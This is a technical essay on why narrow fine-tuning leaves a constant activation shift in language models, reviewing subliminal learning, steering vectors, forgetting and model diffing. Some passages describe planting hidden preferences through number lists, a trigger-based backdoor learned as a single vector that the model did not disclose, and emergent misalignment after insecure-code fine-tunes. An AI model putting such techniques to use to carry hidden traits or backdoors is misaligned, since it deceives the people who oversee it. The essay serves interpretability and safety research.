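Fine-tuning a model on cake documents also changes its activations on web pages about council meetings and football, though in principle the change could have been limited to text about cakes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues suggest that this happens because all the training examples share a concept, so the model can lower its loss by representing that concept all the time. They don't work out how training would lead the model to do this, and they describe the underlying mechanism as unclear.

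A short theoretical argument about idealised training gives a candidate mechanism, and experiments support several of its steps.

### What adds up and what cancels

Suppose fine-tuning can change only a vector b, which the model adds to every token's activation at one layer. The vector starts at zero.

Let g(t) be the gradient of the total loss with respect to the activation at token t. A small move along g(t) raises the loss, and a small move against it lowers the loss. The model adds the same b at every token, so the gradient of the average loss with respect to b is the average of g(t) over all T training tokens:

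gradient on b = (1/T) × (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T))

Each g(t) splits into the mean m and a remainder r(t), just as the activation difference split into c and v(x):

g(t) = m + r(t)

The remainders, which differ from token to token, sum to zero, so the gradient on b is m, the part the tokens share. A training step therefore changes b by −ηm, where η is the step size.

A real training step uses a limited batch of text, so the remainders don't cancel exactly. But with enough tokens, a shared part that is too faint to detect on any one of them becomes detectable, as in the averages over 10,000 texts.

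After pretraining, a model's average gradient on broad text should be close to zero, because pretraining could already have made any constant adjustment that helps. Switching to narrow data moves that average away from zero.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured an average gradient of this kind in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. In subliminal learning, one copy of a model writes lists of numbers under an instruction, here to love cats. They averaged the gradient at the marker that opens the assistant's reply over 1,024 prompts, both for these lists and for lists written without the instruction. Compared with the ordinary lists, the lists written under the instruction pushed the activation slightly but consistently in the same direction as the instruction itself does. The lists have no visible topic, but the derivation only requires their gradients to share a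 component.

### A worked example

Suppose that topic words such as "oven" and "batter" make up 1 per cent of ordinary text and 20 per cent of the fine-tuning text. The original model gives them a combined probability p of 1 per cent at every position. Suppose also that fine-tuning can only add a constant k to the score of every topic word, which adds k to their combined log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

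The gradient of the average loss with respect to k is p − 0.20, the predicted frequency minus the actual one. It starts at −0.19, so training raises k, and it reaches zero when p = 0.20. The best constant is therefore the difference between the two log-odds:

k = ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −1.39 + 4.60 ≈ 3.21

This multiplies the odds of a topic word by about 25. The table gives the loss per token in nats, the unit of −log p when the logarithm is natural. This loss covers only the prediction of whether the next word is a topic word.

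| Text | Loss before | Loss after adding k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning text | 0.93 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Ordinary text | 0.06 | 0.24 | +0.18 |

The model gets worse at ordinary text because it now predicts baking words in a fifth of all positions. Narrow training doesn't correct this because the training set contains no ordinary text unless someone mixes it in. On ordinary text, the gradient would be p − 0.01, which turns positive as soon as k rises above zero and would pull k back down. The example also implies how removing the shift from a tuned model should change the two losses, a prediction that Minder and colleagues tested.

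The saving of 0.43 nats is an overestimate, because real models use context. A few sentences into a baking manual, the original model already gives baking words a higher probability. Suppose it gives them 1 per cent on a tenth of the tokens and 15 per cent on the rest, while their true frequency is 20 per cent throughout. The best single constant for both groups is then only about 0.47, and it saves less than 0.02 nats per token.

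A shift in the middle of the network may do better than this, because its effect on the word scores varies with the context and could be larger where the context reveals little. Still, the calculation suggests that a large gain on the fine-tuning text may not be the main reason for a constant shift, because a small gain is enough if nothing in the loss opposes the shift.

### How a change in the weights becomes a constant

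Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add a free vector b. It changes weight matrices, and a matrix multiplies its input, so its effect ought to depend on the text. The simplest case is a LoRA update of rank 1, which changes a layer's output by

b(a·h)

Here h is the activation that enters the matrix, and a and b are trained vectors. The update adds b scaled by a·h, which measures how far h points along a.

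If activations have a large common mean μ, each activation is h = μ + e, where e differs from token to token, and a·h = a·μ + a·e. The update adds (a·h)b, so if a·μ = 10 and a·e is between −1 and 1, it adds between 9b and 11b whatever the text is about. Without the common mean, it would add between −b and b, averaging zero.

Activations do have such a mean. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), which also models activations as a shared mean plus noise, reports that two random activations from the same layer often have a cosine similarity above 0.5. If their deviations from the mean are unrelated, a similarity of 0.5 implies that the mean is as long as a typical deviation. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) describes earlier work in which Biś and colleagues found that a model's representations drift together in one direction. After they subtracted the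 average, the representations pointed almost evenly in all directions.

The most detailed evidence comes from research on training models with four-bit numbers, which a few extreme activation values make difficult. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced many of those values to a shared offset. In the deepest layer of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, nearly every token's activation had a positive cosine similarity with the mean activation. The mean also grew relative to the typical activation during training, most in the early and middle layers.

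Their paper also contains an identity that extends the argument from LoRA to full fine-tuning. For a weight matrix W, let h(t) be the input at token t and g(t) the gradient at the output. The gradient on W is the sum of the products g(t)h(t)ᵀ, and it splits exactly into two parts:

gradient on W = Σ r(t)e(t)ᵀ + T m μᵀ

The first part links particular inputs to particular corrections, and could teach a model to recommend 450°F when someone asks about ovens. The second part contains only the two means. A training step along it changes the output for a new activation h by −ηT m(μ·h), which has the form b(a·h), with a equal to μ and b pointing against the average gradient. If μ·h is about the same for a football report as for a cake recipe, the step changes both outputs in nearly the same way.

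How constant the push is depends on the deviations from the mean, μ. Suppose μ is as long as a typical deviation, and the deviations spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions. Then only about 1/√2,000 of a deviation's length, or 2 per cent, lies along μ, so the push varies by about 2 per cent from token to token. Real deviations are larger in some directions than in others, so the push could vary much more.

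The second part of the identity requires a mean in both the activations and the gradients. Cao, Huang and colleagues found a much weaker mean in the gradients than in the activations, but they measured gradients during pretraining on broad web text, where the derivation predicts a weak mean. Repeating the measurement during a narrow fine-tune would be a good test.

Training could also learn the more selective rule, "expect baking when the text is about baking". But every example in the cake set is about baking, so this rule and "always expect baking" make the same predictions there and have the same loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, interpret their results similarly. They fine-tuned 32-billion-weight Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code and compared how activations shifted on training prompts and on unrelated test questions.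 They could reconstruct the test shifts from the 128 main directions of the training shifts, with cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9.

That is far more than one direction, and the shifts were more alike on some questions than on others. The more a question's original activation overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more its shift resembled theirs. At the middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in resemblance, compared with 3 per cent for overlap with random directions. At the last layer it accounted for only 26 per cent. b(a·h) would produce roughly this pattern, because every text gets some shift from the common mean, and texts that resemble the training data get more.

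### Replacing a fine-tune with one vector

If the derivation is right, a single vector should reproduce much of a fine-tune's effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B, using tasks whose training examples never state what the model is meant to learn. In one task, the model learns to pick the risky option in a series of choices and is then tested on whether it describes itself as risky. In another, it learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities and must work out which city "City 12345" is. In a third, it sees inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and is later asked what the function does.

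The researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a single layer, which often worked as well as adapting every layer. They then recorded the vectors that the adapter added at the last 20 tokens of each of two texts, a training example and a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the enemy fleet before Trafalgar. The adapter could write in 64 independent directions, but the 40 vectors lay almost along one line, and nearly all of their 780 pairs had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1.

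However, the absolute value discards the sign. An adapter that added 3b on the training example and −3b on the Trafalgar passage would also score 1, although its average effect would be zero. Cosine similarity also ignores length. The measurement is therefore good evidence for a single b, but it doesn't show how much a·h varies. It also leaves out the first tokens of each text, where the adapter's vectors sometimes became very long. Minder and colleagues relied most on those positions.

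Wang and colleagues next extracted the common direction, scaled it to match the adapter's average effect, and added it to the original model. On the function task, this reproduced much of the generalisation, but the results were weaker than the adapter's and varied more between runs. Vectors that they trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on the risk, city and function tasks.

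The researchers added these trained vectors only at the code name in the city and function tasks, and only at the last token before the answer in the risk task. These runs show that one vector can carry what the fine-tune taught, but not that it would work as a constant shift, added at every token. A task also has no unique vector. Several training runs on the same function produced vectors with little similarity to one another, though some of the difference may be left over from the different random vectors they started from.

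In the last task, the model had to learn a backdoor, choosing risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. A fixed vector at the last token achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, so a constant shift can produce conditional behaviour even though the vector is the same with or without the trigger. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the trigger has an effect when it is present. The test of generalisation was whether the model would report that it had a backdoor. It didn't, but neither did the LoRA version, so the task doesn't show that a vector is the weaker method.

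Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, did add their vectors at every token. They froze four models, inserted one trainable vector after each layer, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B gets 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training and testing on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

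| Model | Original | Vectors only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

With other combinations of training and test problems, the vectors ranged from about 8 points ahead of full fine-tuning to 7 points behind. Some of the rise from near zero probably came from better formatting, since an answer counted only if the model put it in a box. The researchers allowed only constant vectors, so the result shows how much constants can do but not whether unrestricted training would produce them.

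### When ordinary training finds the vector

The subliminal-learning experiments address that question because the researchers trained an ordinary LoRA adapter and looked for the vector afterwards. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 of the cat lover's number lists. The model then named cats as its favourite animal about 68 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. During training, the average shift in its activations aligned increasingly with the shift that the instruction to love cats produces. For a control model trained on ordinary number lists, the cosine similarity with that instruction's shift stayed at about 0.1.

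Adding the fine-tuned model's average shift to the original model raised its preference for cats, and undoing the change along that direction in the fine-tuned model removed more than half of the preference. Adding the instruction's vector to the original model at the marker before the reply also lowered the loss on the cat lover's lists, as the derivation requires. The loss fell from 0.727 to 0.682 nats per token, about a third of the reduction that the instruction itself achieves.

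The effect doesn't depend on the vector having a meaning. Blank and colleagues also steered a model with random vectors while it wrote number lists, and models trained on those lists learned the random vectors too.

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used a setup close to the derivation's idealised fine-tune. They generated number lists from a model under a steering vector, then froze a fresh copy of the model and trained only a single vector, its strength and the range of layers that received it on those lists. The trained vector had a high cosine similarity with the original steering vector, so the numbers alone contained enough information to recover it.

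The two groups disagree about the conditions for transfer. Blank and colleagues found that the preference transfers only with LoRA and an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Under plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients outweighed the small shared component. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer with full fine-tuning, and also with plain gradient descent after searching for suitable settings. Their steering vectors produce a stronger signal than an instruction does, which may explain the difference.

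In both studies, the model that wrote the training data differed from the original by roughly one vector. Imitating that model means learning the vector, which makes a constant shift especially likely. The cake documents were not written by such a model.

### What one vector leaves out

Experiments on emergent misalignment are closer to the usual narrow fine-tune. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code and averaged the resulting activation differences over 6,000 coding requests. They then added these average vectors to the original models' activations and measured how often the models gave coherent, harmful answers to a benchmark of harmful requests. For Qwen3.5 27B, the rate was 0 per cent in the original model, 20 per cent after fine-tuning and 23 per cent in the original model with the vectors added.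 The vectors raised the rate in all six models tested, while vectors from a model trained on secure code had no comparable effect.

But they had multiplied the vectors by three and used a separate one at each of several layers. In a test of different strengths on the 27-billion-parameter model, the vectors at their natural size produced one harmful answer in 313. At 2.5 times that size, 37 per cent of answers were harmful, and at five times, the model wrote mostly gibberish. So the direction can cause harmful answers, but at the size training gave it, it doesn't account for the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The averages also came from coding requests, so they may differ from the shift on unrelated text.

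A rank-1 LoRA adapter can also induce emergent misalignment, as Cao, Lou and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Turner and colleagues. Such an adapter adds b(a·h) to the layer's output. This addition always lies along b, but its size can vary with the input, which may matter.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that a constant vector can generalise less well than fine-tuning when a model learns a skill rather than a preference. They trained a model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a second copy on the first one's answers to unrelated prompts, with digits and task words filtered out. The second copy's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and those from a single vector optimised for the task explained 39 per cent. On inputs outside the training range, however, the copy explained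 29 per cent and the vector only 11.

Counting letters gave a similar result. The original model was right 27 per cent of the time, the best vector raised this to 49 per cent, and the fine-tuned copy reached 60 per cent. When the correct count was higher than any in the training data, the fine-tuned copy was right 11 per cent of the time, while the original model with the vector was never right.

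A model fine-tuned on false baking advice presumably needs both a constant shift and an input-dependent change. A constant vector can bias the model toward text like professional baking manuals on every input, but the model also needs to use the content of each question to answer 450°F to one and a quarter of a cup of vanilla to another.

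## Is the shift a form of overfitting?

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they argue that a constant shift towards the training examples' shared concept lowers the loss on those examples but raises it on other text. If so, removing the shift from a tuned model should raise its loss on the fine-tuning data and lower its loss on unrelated text, as in the worked example with baking words.

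Predicting that the loss will fall on unrelated text is much riskier than predicting that it will rise on the fine-tuning data, because interfering with a working model usually raises its loss. Training lowered the loss on the fine-tuning data, so undoing almost any part of what it changed should raise that loss again.

### Removing the shift

The researchers ran the original and tuned models side by side on the same text. At the middle layer, they replaced the tuned model's component along the shift c with the original model's component and left the rest of the activation alone:

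new h = P h(original) + (I − P) h(tuned), where P = c cᵀ / |c|²

Multiplying a vector by the projection matrix P keeps only the part along c, and multiplying by I − P keeps the rest. The researchers made this replacement at every token, then ran the tuned model's later layers to complete the prediction.

Since d is the tuned activation minus the original one, the formula simplifies:

new h = h(tuned) − P d = h(tuned) − ((c·d)/(c·c)) c

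So the procedure subtracts a multiple of c, and the multiple depends on how far fine-tuning moved that particular activation along c. In the invented model with three-number activations, where c = (0, 3, −1), it works out like this:

| Text | Tuned activation | Multiple of c removed | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | (3, 4, 4) | 1.0 | (3, 1, 5) |
| Football result | (3, 2, 2) | 1.3 | (3, −1.9, 3.3) |
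| Tax form | (1, 7, 5) | 0.7 | (1, 4.9, 5.7) |

The multiples average exactly 1 because c is the mean of the three differences. They don't have to average 1 on other kinds of text. If fine-tuning had moved the activation on a cake recipe by 3c, the procedure would remove all 3c, although the constant shift is only c.

Word-game models change more on word-game prompts than on neutral ones, and a cake model probably changes more on cake documents. Some of the rise in loss on fine-tuning data in the first prediction could therefore come from removing a response to cake text that happens to lie along the same direction as c. Subtracting c itself from every activation would test the constant part more cleanly.

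To score the replacement, Minder and colleagues define its causal effect on a data set as a change in cross-entropy, which is the average −log p loss used in training:

causal effect = loss of the tuned model with the replacement − loss of the tuned model without it

A positive effect means the tuned model predicts the data worse once the shift is removed. If the shift is a form of overfitting, the effect should be positive on the fine-tuning data and negative on web text.

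### Choosing a fair control

Replacing an activation's component along any direction could damage the model's performance, so the test needs other directions for comparison. Random vectors are too weak a control. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/2,000 of the squared length of d. Replacing the component along it would barely change the activation, so the loss would barely change even in a model that such replacements easily damage.

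Differences between real activations, such as those on two randomly chosen tokens, are a stricter control. They lie along directions in which the model's activations vary, so later layers are more likely to use them.

Minder and colleagues describe their controls inconsistently, as 50 randomly sampled vectors in the main analysis and as 64 randomly sampled activation differences in a follow-up. The controls in the main analysis had an effect close to zero, so the researchers conclude that the replacement doesn't disrupt the model arbitrarily. That conclusion is sound if the vectors were differences between real activations, but if they were plain random numbers, an effect close to zero was nearly guaranteed.

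### What happened in three models

The researchers tested models trained on false facts, using shifts measured at several token positions and averaging the effects over the facts.

| Model | Loss on fine-tuning data after removal | Loss on web text after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rises | Falls |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rises | Falls |
| Gemma 3 1B | Rises | Rises, but by less |

The Llama model is "Llama 3.2 8B" in the paper's text but 1B in the figure captions. The captions are almost certainly right, because Meta never released a Llama 3.2 with 8 billion weights. The number of false facts included in the averages also differs between the text and the captions, with five in one and three in the other.

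Both predictions hold in the Qwen and Llama models. The fall in loss on web text is good evidence that the shift does harm there, because generic damage from the replacement would have raised the loss. The test may understate the harm because it removes the shift at only one layer, and the later layers, which fine-tuning also changed, could add some of it back.

The riskier prediction fails for Gemma. Minder and colleagues hypothesize, but don't test, that fine-tuning changed this model so much that its later computations came to depend on the removed directions. If so, restoring the original model's values along those directions would be harmful on any text. The near-zero effect of the control directions doesn't show whether this is right, because the hypothesis concerns the shift's own directions.

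A little algebra shows what the hypothesis would explain. Suppose the replacement causes some disruption D on any text, the shift saves an amount B on the fine-tuning data, and it costs an amount H on web text. The two causal effects are then:

effect on fine-tuning data = B + D

effect on web text = D − H

With B = 0.43 and H = 0.18, as in the baking example, a disruption of 0.30 would give effects of +0.73 and +0.12. This matches Gemma's pattern, even though the shift in this example makes web text harder to predict. The same pattern would also appear if H were zero. If the disruption D is about equal on both kinds of text, subtracting the web-text effect from the fine-tuning effect cancels D and leaves B + H, which is positive in all three models. The shift therefore suits the fine-tuning data better than web text in all three, but for Gemma this doesn't show that the shift makes web text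 harder to predict.

Removing the shift gradually could separate the two possibilities. If the shift harms web text and full removal only breaks something else, then removing a tenth of it might lower the loss before further removal raises it. If the loss rises from the start, the overfitting explanation is in more trouble. (Models trained on a mixture of false facts and web text also get slightly worse on web text after the removal, but there the shift may partly reflect the web text itself.)

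### Is "overfitting" the right word?

Overfitting usually means that a model does better on its training examples than on new examples from the same source. A student overfits in the same way by memorising the answers to last year's exam and then doing badly on this year's, which covers the same syllabus.

A test for overfitting in the usual sense would use new synthetic documents about baking, written by the same generator as the cake model's training data but kept out of training. The removal test compares the fine-tuning data with web text, which comes from a different source, so it doesn't measure overfitting in that sense.

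The shift would probably also pass the usual test for overfitting, which uses held-out documents. If "oven" and similar words make up 20 per cent of the training text, they should make up about 20 per cent of new text from the same generator, so the same constant should fit both.

The sampling error is tiny. Even if the words in each document were so alike that each of the 40,000 documents counted as a single observation, the estimated share of topic words would have a standard error of only √(0.2 × 0.8/40,000), or 0.2 percentage points. A shift of 2,000 numbers can fit more chance patterns in the sample than a single constant can, but it still has little capacity to memorise 20 million tokens.

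Minder and colleagues found that the shift gets weaker with fewer training examples, whereas ordinary overfitting tends to get worse. This is another hint that the shift differs from ordinary overfitting, though a smaller training set probably also meant fewer training steps.

Running the removal test on held-out cake documents would check this directly. If the loss rose about as much on those as on the training documents, the shift would be a general adaptation to cake documents. If it rose much less, the shift would be partly specific to the training documents, which would be a form of overfitting.

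Minder and colleagues clearly use the word more loosely, to mean that a model fits a narrow kind of text too closely and loses some of its ability on everything else. Their results support the claim of overfitting in this sense for two of the three models. But using the word this way suggests the wrong remedies. Standard remedies for overfitting include collecting more examples from the same source and stopping when the loss on held-out examples begins to rise. More cake documents wouldn't discourage a constant bias towards cake, and the loss on held-out cake documents wouldn't reveal the problem.

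### Catastrophic forgetting

Minder and colleagues compared the strong mark that narrow training leaves to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data harms a model's earlier abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) credits early work on catastrophic forgetting to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that training on a new task can overwrite weights that earlier tasks relied on. In language models, the result is a loss of general knowledge and reasoning after fine-tuning on a narrow data set.

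This idea fits the removal test better than overfitting does. Removing the shift improves the tuned model's predictions on web text, which resembles its pretraining data.

It also fits the derivation of the shift, in which a constant push survives because nothing in the loss opposes it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) supplies the missing opposition by adding a second term:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × loss on replay data

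Replay data are examples of what the model could already handle, and λ sets their weight. In these experiments, models trained with standard fine-tuning learned the new task well but forgot the pretraining distribution. Adding the extra term eliminated the forgetting, even when the model had generated all the replay data itself. This suggests that learning a new task doesn't require a harmful constant shift, although training can allow one.

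In the baking example, the pull towards a constant is strongest at the first step and fades as the predictions improve. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much one training step can make a model forget. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is fixed, this bound is largest when the loss on the new data is high, which is also typically early in fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tracked the constant shift step by step in the cake models, but if it is linked to forgetting, most of it should appear early.

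#### How much of the forgetting is the shift?

*Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting as the rise in loss, relative to the original model, on text like that used in pretraining. Combining this measure with the removal test would give the shift's share of the damage:

share = (tuned loss − loss after removal) / (tuned loss − original loss)

Suppose fine-tuning raised the loss on web text from 2.90 to 3.00, and removing the shift lowered it to 2.96. The shift would then account for 0.04/0.10, or 40 per cent, of the forgetting. The causal effect that Minder and colleagues report is only the numerator of this fraction, so their results show that the shift contributes to forgetting in two models but not whether the contribution is large.

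Web text is also a stand-in for the original pretraining data, which the developers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma haven't published. For the same reason, *Replay on Demand* used a public corpus with a newer Qwen model and warned that loss on such a substitute may track the model's original abilities less closely. Average loss can miss some declines in ability altogether. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the *CapTrack* experiments found that forgetting also affects how reliably models follow instructions, how well they handle other languages and how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

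Forgetting may also depend on the model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. The removal test covers only models at the bottom of that range. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), in its review of earlier work, notes that Haque found some models deteriorate sharply while others barely change. These findings make Gemma's different result less odd, but they don't explain it.

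#### Forgetting elsewhere in the network

The constant shift is probably not the only source of forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different groups of weights during training and found that, in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, which convert the final activation into a score for each token. The affected embeddings belonged to tokens that rarely appeared in the new text.

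This mechanism can't explain the harm to web text predictions in most of the narrowly tuned models, because their LoRA training left the output embeddings unchanged. The two effects also respond differently to repairs made after training. In *A Deafening Silence*, restoring the altered output embeddings reversed less than 5 per cent of the forgetting, and the effective remedy was to change how the optimiser updated them during training. Removing the constant shift improves predictions on web text in the Qwen and Llama models, though it is unknown what share of the total harm this reverses.

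Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, also repaired models after training. They undid some of the weight changes from fine-tuning, choosing which to undo partly by their size relative to the original weights. Across eight data sets, this limited forgetting to 0.25 per cent and kept 99.67 per cent of the accuracy on the new tasks.

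That is a better trade-off than removing the constant shift, which makes the fine-tuning data harder to predict in every model tested. However, the two results use different measures. A model can keep giving the right answer while assigning it a lower probability, so loss can rise without accuracy falling. A cake model without its shift might still recommend 450°F when asked, and only stop predicting baking words in unrelated text. Minder and colleagues report the loss after removal but not the model's answers about cake.

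#### Lost or only hidden?

A model that seems to have forgotten an ability after fine-tuning may still have it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* reviews work by Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces, rather than erasing what it can do. A model fine-tuned on baking documents might still be able to write council reports, but start out too likely to treat any text as a baking document.

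The removal test gives this reading some support. For each token, it replaces only one number in the tuned model, the activation's component along c, with the original model's value. The other roughly 2,000 dimensions and all the later layers still come from the tuned model. When this replacement improves predictions on web text, the tuned model must have kept the ability to make the better predictions, and the shift was interfering with it.

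## Does the shift encode a concept the model already had?

According to the semantic-prior explanation, the original model could already represent a concept such as baking, cats or share trading, and narrow fine-tuning raises the baseline probability the model assigns to that concept on every text. This explanation addresses what the constant shift contains, while the overfitting explanation addresses why such a shift lowers the training loss.

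"Expectation" can be made precise with Bayes' rule. If a model is in effect weighing up whether a text is about baking, then

ln odds(baking, given the text) = ln odds(baking) + evidence from the text

The first term on the right is the prior, the expectation before reading anything. Adding the same constant on every text amounts to changing the prior. The constant of 3.21 from the earlier baking example would move the odds from 1:99 to about 1:4. If the first ten words of a council report then reduce the odds by a factor of a thousand, they fall to 1:4,000 in the tuned model and 1:99,000 in the original, and neither model is likely to mention cake. A changed prior therefore matters most early in a text.

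Kotha and colleagues explain forgetting in the same way, except that in their account the model infers which task it faces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also cites several studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted abilities the model already had.

### Cats from numbers

The cat-loving model is the best evidence for this explanation because its training examples are lists of numbers. A shift that only copied the surface of the training text should decode into digits and commas. In Minder and colleagues' published example, Patchscope ranked "cat" fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. An arrow came first, with about 95 per cent of the probability, but arrows are part of the Patchscope prompt. When the researchers steered the model with the shift and asked for a joke about a barista, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

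Two findings count against a rival explanation that doesn't require a concept of cats. Blank and colleagues describe a proposal by Zur and colleagues that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that training that makes certain numbers more likely could also make "cat" more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transfers when the training data exclude the entangled tokens. The trained model also never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, which it might do if training had only made the word more likely.

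The direction of the tuned model's shift also existed before training, since instructing the original model to love cats shifts its activations in a similar direction.

If fine-tuning relies on directions that the model already has, some preferences should be easier to pass on than others. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in three models. For each animal, they measured how often steering the original model produced the preference, and how often training on number lists did. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two rates correlated at 0.75. Neither steering nor training ever produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked well but two passes through the training data did not. After ten passes, the trained model's preference roughly matched the steered model's.

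Qwen surely has information about raccoons, but it seems to lack a single direction, or at least one this method can find, that makes its outputs favor them. "A concept the model already had" therefore has to mean a direction that later layers can use, which is a stronger condition than having information about the concept.

These directions are also specific to a model. In another test, Blank and colleagues steered the model OLMo with its own vectors for ten traits and measured how well it predicted number lists that Qwen had written under the same traits. Steering made the predictions worse. So the lists contain traces of how Qwen's cat direction affects its choice of numbers, which a model with a different internal arrangement can't use.

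### Steering the original model

Minder and colleagues ran both Patchscope and their main steering test on the tuned model. Those tests can't rule out that fine-tuning created a new direction that encodes "cake" only for the later layers that changed along with it. Adding the shift to the original model avoids this problem, because its later layers were never trained on the false documents.

In an online discussion, the researchers said they had tried this in early experiments and seen similar effects. The original model began to write "scientific" documents about cake baking, but without the false facts. They gave no counts, so this is only an informal observation. Blank and colleagues did measure the effect for the cat-loving model, and found that the shift raised the original model's preference for cats.

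The false facts are missing, which suggests that the vector supplied the subject and the style, while the details about baking came from the original model's earlier training.

The decoded tokens often come in several languages, which also suggests that the shift encodes a concept rather than a list of words. For the cake model based on Gemma 3 1B, the top Patchscope tokens were "Culinary", at 52 per cent, and the Korean word for "you", at 40 per cent. The Korean words for "art" and "science" were at about 1 per cent each. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, applied Minder and colleagues' readouts to the cake model based on Qwen3 1.7B and found baking terms in both English and Chinese.

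The mixture of languages shows that the shift works through associations the model already had, but not that training favoured the concept over the words. Models tend to represent translations similarly, so a change that promotes "science" will tend to promote its Korean equivalent, even if training responded only to how often English words appeared.

### The topic without the details

A model can have a concept of baking without encoding the claim that professionals set the oven to 450°F. If the shift only raises an existing expectation, the model must encode such details elsewhere.

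Brzozowski and colleagues recovered many of them from the models' output probabilities. They used the same 20 false-fact models as Minder and colleagues. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, leaves out the chat formatting, so the model continues a document instead of answering a user. The document starts out empty or with a single word: "The", "In", "A" or "It". At each step, the method samples the next token using a score that exaggerates the difference between the two models:

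score = (1 + β) ln p(tuned) − β ln p(original)

With β = 1, each token's weight is p(tuned)²/p(original). Suppose the text so far is "Preheat the oven to". The tuned model gives 350°F a probability of 50 per cent and 450°F a probability of 30 per cent, while the original gives them 70 and 2 per cent. The weights are then 0.36 for 350°F and 4.5 for 450°F, so the method would sample 450°F about 93 per cent of the time if these were the only options.

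The method considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the tuned model's top choice. Without this limit, if fine-tuning had raised a meaningless token's probability from one in ten million to one in a thousand, the token would have a weight of 10 and rank above both temperatures.

For each model, the researchers generated ten texts of up to 300 tokens from each of the five openings. One language model summarised the 50 texts, and another graded the summary three times. A summary scored 2 if it identified only the broad topic, 4 if it identified two to four specific facts, and 5 if it identified five or more. Summaries for 16 of the 20 models averaged at least 4. The activation readout averaged 2.42 on the same scale, and the contrastive method scored higher than the readout on 19 of the 20 models.

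For the drug-approval model based on Gemma 3 1B, the contrastive texts included the drug's name (Relyvrio), the committee's supposed 12–0 vote, the 37 per cent reduction in functional decline and the 6.2 months of extra survival. The same model's activation readout contained medical and regulatory vocabulary, but no drug name or figures.

The researchers also varied the contrast and the safeguard. The table gives the average grade over the five topics.

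| Model | Safeguard | No contrast (β = 0) | Default contrast (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | On | 3.71 | 4.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Off | 2.84 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 1.82 | 3.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 3.13 | 3.96 |

At β = 0 the original model plays no part, and the tuned Gemma models still reveal specific facts when they continue an almost empty prompt. Fine-tuning has changed their prior, since with almost no context they write something like their training documents. For the larger Qwen models, the safeguard hides much of this effect. Brzozowski and colleagues attribute this to larger models spreading their probability over more varied text, which leaves the tokens that fine-tuning promoted below the safeguard's cut-off.

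#### Where the details might be

The contrastive method runs the whole tuned model at every step, so it can't show which part stores the facts. One plausible account is that the raised expectation makes the model start writing a baking manual, whose first lines become context, and context-dependent changes then supply details such as 450°F. In that case, the input-dependent part of the activation difference, v(x), would carry the details, and the constant shift c would carry only the subject and style.

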